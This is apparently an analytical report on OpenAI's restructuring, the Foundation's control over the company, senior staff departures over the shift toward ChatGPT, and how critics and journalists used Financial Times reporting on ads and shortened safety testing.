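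The effect of the Foundation's control depends on whether its directors use it. They also sit on the company's board, so to block a decision they would sometimes have to overrule themselves. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in company shares, so if its committee held back a lucrative model for safety reasons, it could shrink the Foundation's charitable budget. Taylor presents this link as an advantage, because the nonprofit gets richer as the business succeeds.

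Both attorneys general have promised to keep watching, and Delaware's said her office was "not shy" about going to court. Musk's $150bn lawsuit did not stop the restructuring, and a jury rejected it in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was a major legal victory for OpenAI, but the jurors were ruling on Musk's claims and didn't have to decide whether the new structure protects the public well. Microsoft and OpenAI had loosened their ties again in April 2026, leaving more room for other partnerships (Dellinger, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*).

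### Why senior staff left

In early February 2026 the FT reported that OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term research and that senior staff had left over the change. It cited ten current and former employees. The Irish Times reprinted the story as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing power. People close to the company said that those who did not work on large language models often had their requests denied, or got too little to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected.

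Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". Chen and the employees could both be right if he counts long-term work on language models, since OpenAI could then be spending most of its computing power on research but very little on work outside language models. The FT published no figures that would show whether this is the case. Ten sources are a good number for a claim about a company's priorities, although people who had lost out were probably more willing to talk.

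The FT named three people who had left for quite different reasons. Jerry Tworek, who led the work on "reasoning" models, wanted to study how a model can keep learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders refused him more staff and computing power. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, also disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought language models were more promising. The dispute was partly scientific, and a nonprofit lab with limited computing power could easily have had the same one.

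Andrea Vallone's departure has the most to do with safety. She led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, and left for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of people who were becoming attached to the chatbot. People keep using a product they are attached to, so her mission may have conflicted with OpenAI's commercial interests. But Vallone did not comment, and the FT's story doesn't explain what made the job impossible.

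Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and promoting the company, according to TechBriefly (2026). His account is a reason to read OpenAI's economic research with some care, but it has little to do with whether the company's models are dangerous.

Jenny Xiao, an investor at Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, thought the shift was sound. She argued that whether OpenAI has the best model is "the wrong question", because its advantage is the hundreds of millions of people who are used to ChatGPT and unlikely to switch. Her argument is reasonable, and keeping that large audience would also help an advertising business. But OpenAI's revenue stalled in autumn 2026 after a new model disappointed, so model quality may matter more than Xiao allowed.

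More senior people left in the summer of 2026, including Heidecke and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, one source described the wider executive departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. That may be unfair to some of them, but they did not necessarily all leave in protest.

### How critics used the reporting

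Opponents of the restructuring don't seem to have relied much on these stories. Musk asked for an injunction three days before the advertising interview appeared, and Brundage objected more than three months before the story on safety testing. The open letter came out soon after that story, but its question about safeguards is based on Altman's testimony to Congress. Later court papers show no clear sign of using any of the FT reporting described here.

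Journalists made most of the connections. ITPro, for example, linked possible ads to both OpenAI's change of structure and the cost of AI. The cost is relevant, but OpenAI didn't need a new structure to sell ads, because the nonprofit could have allowed them under the old one. The nonprofit still controls OpenAI now that ChatGPT carries ads.

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could really do.

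Windows Central went further and treated the testing story as apparent confirmation of a complaint by Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Leike left in 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The two accounts are consistent, and Leike made his complaint publicly. But Windows Central's headline also included one researcher's estimate of a 99.999999% chance that AI will doom humanity, and shorter tests at one company don't come close to supporting that estimate.

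Critics would need more specific evidence to show that commercial pressure had made a particular model less safe. One example would be an internal record showing that staff skipped a test to meet a launch date, and that the released model had a dangerous ability the test would have caught.
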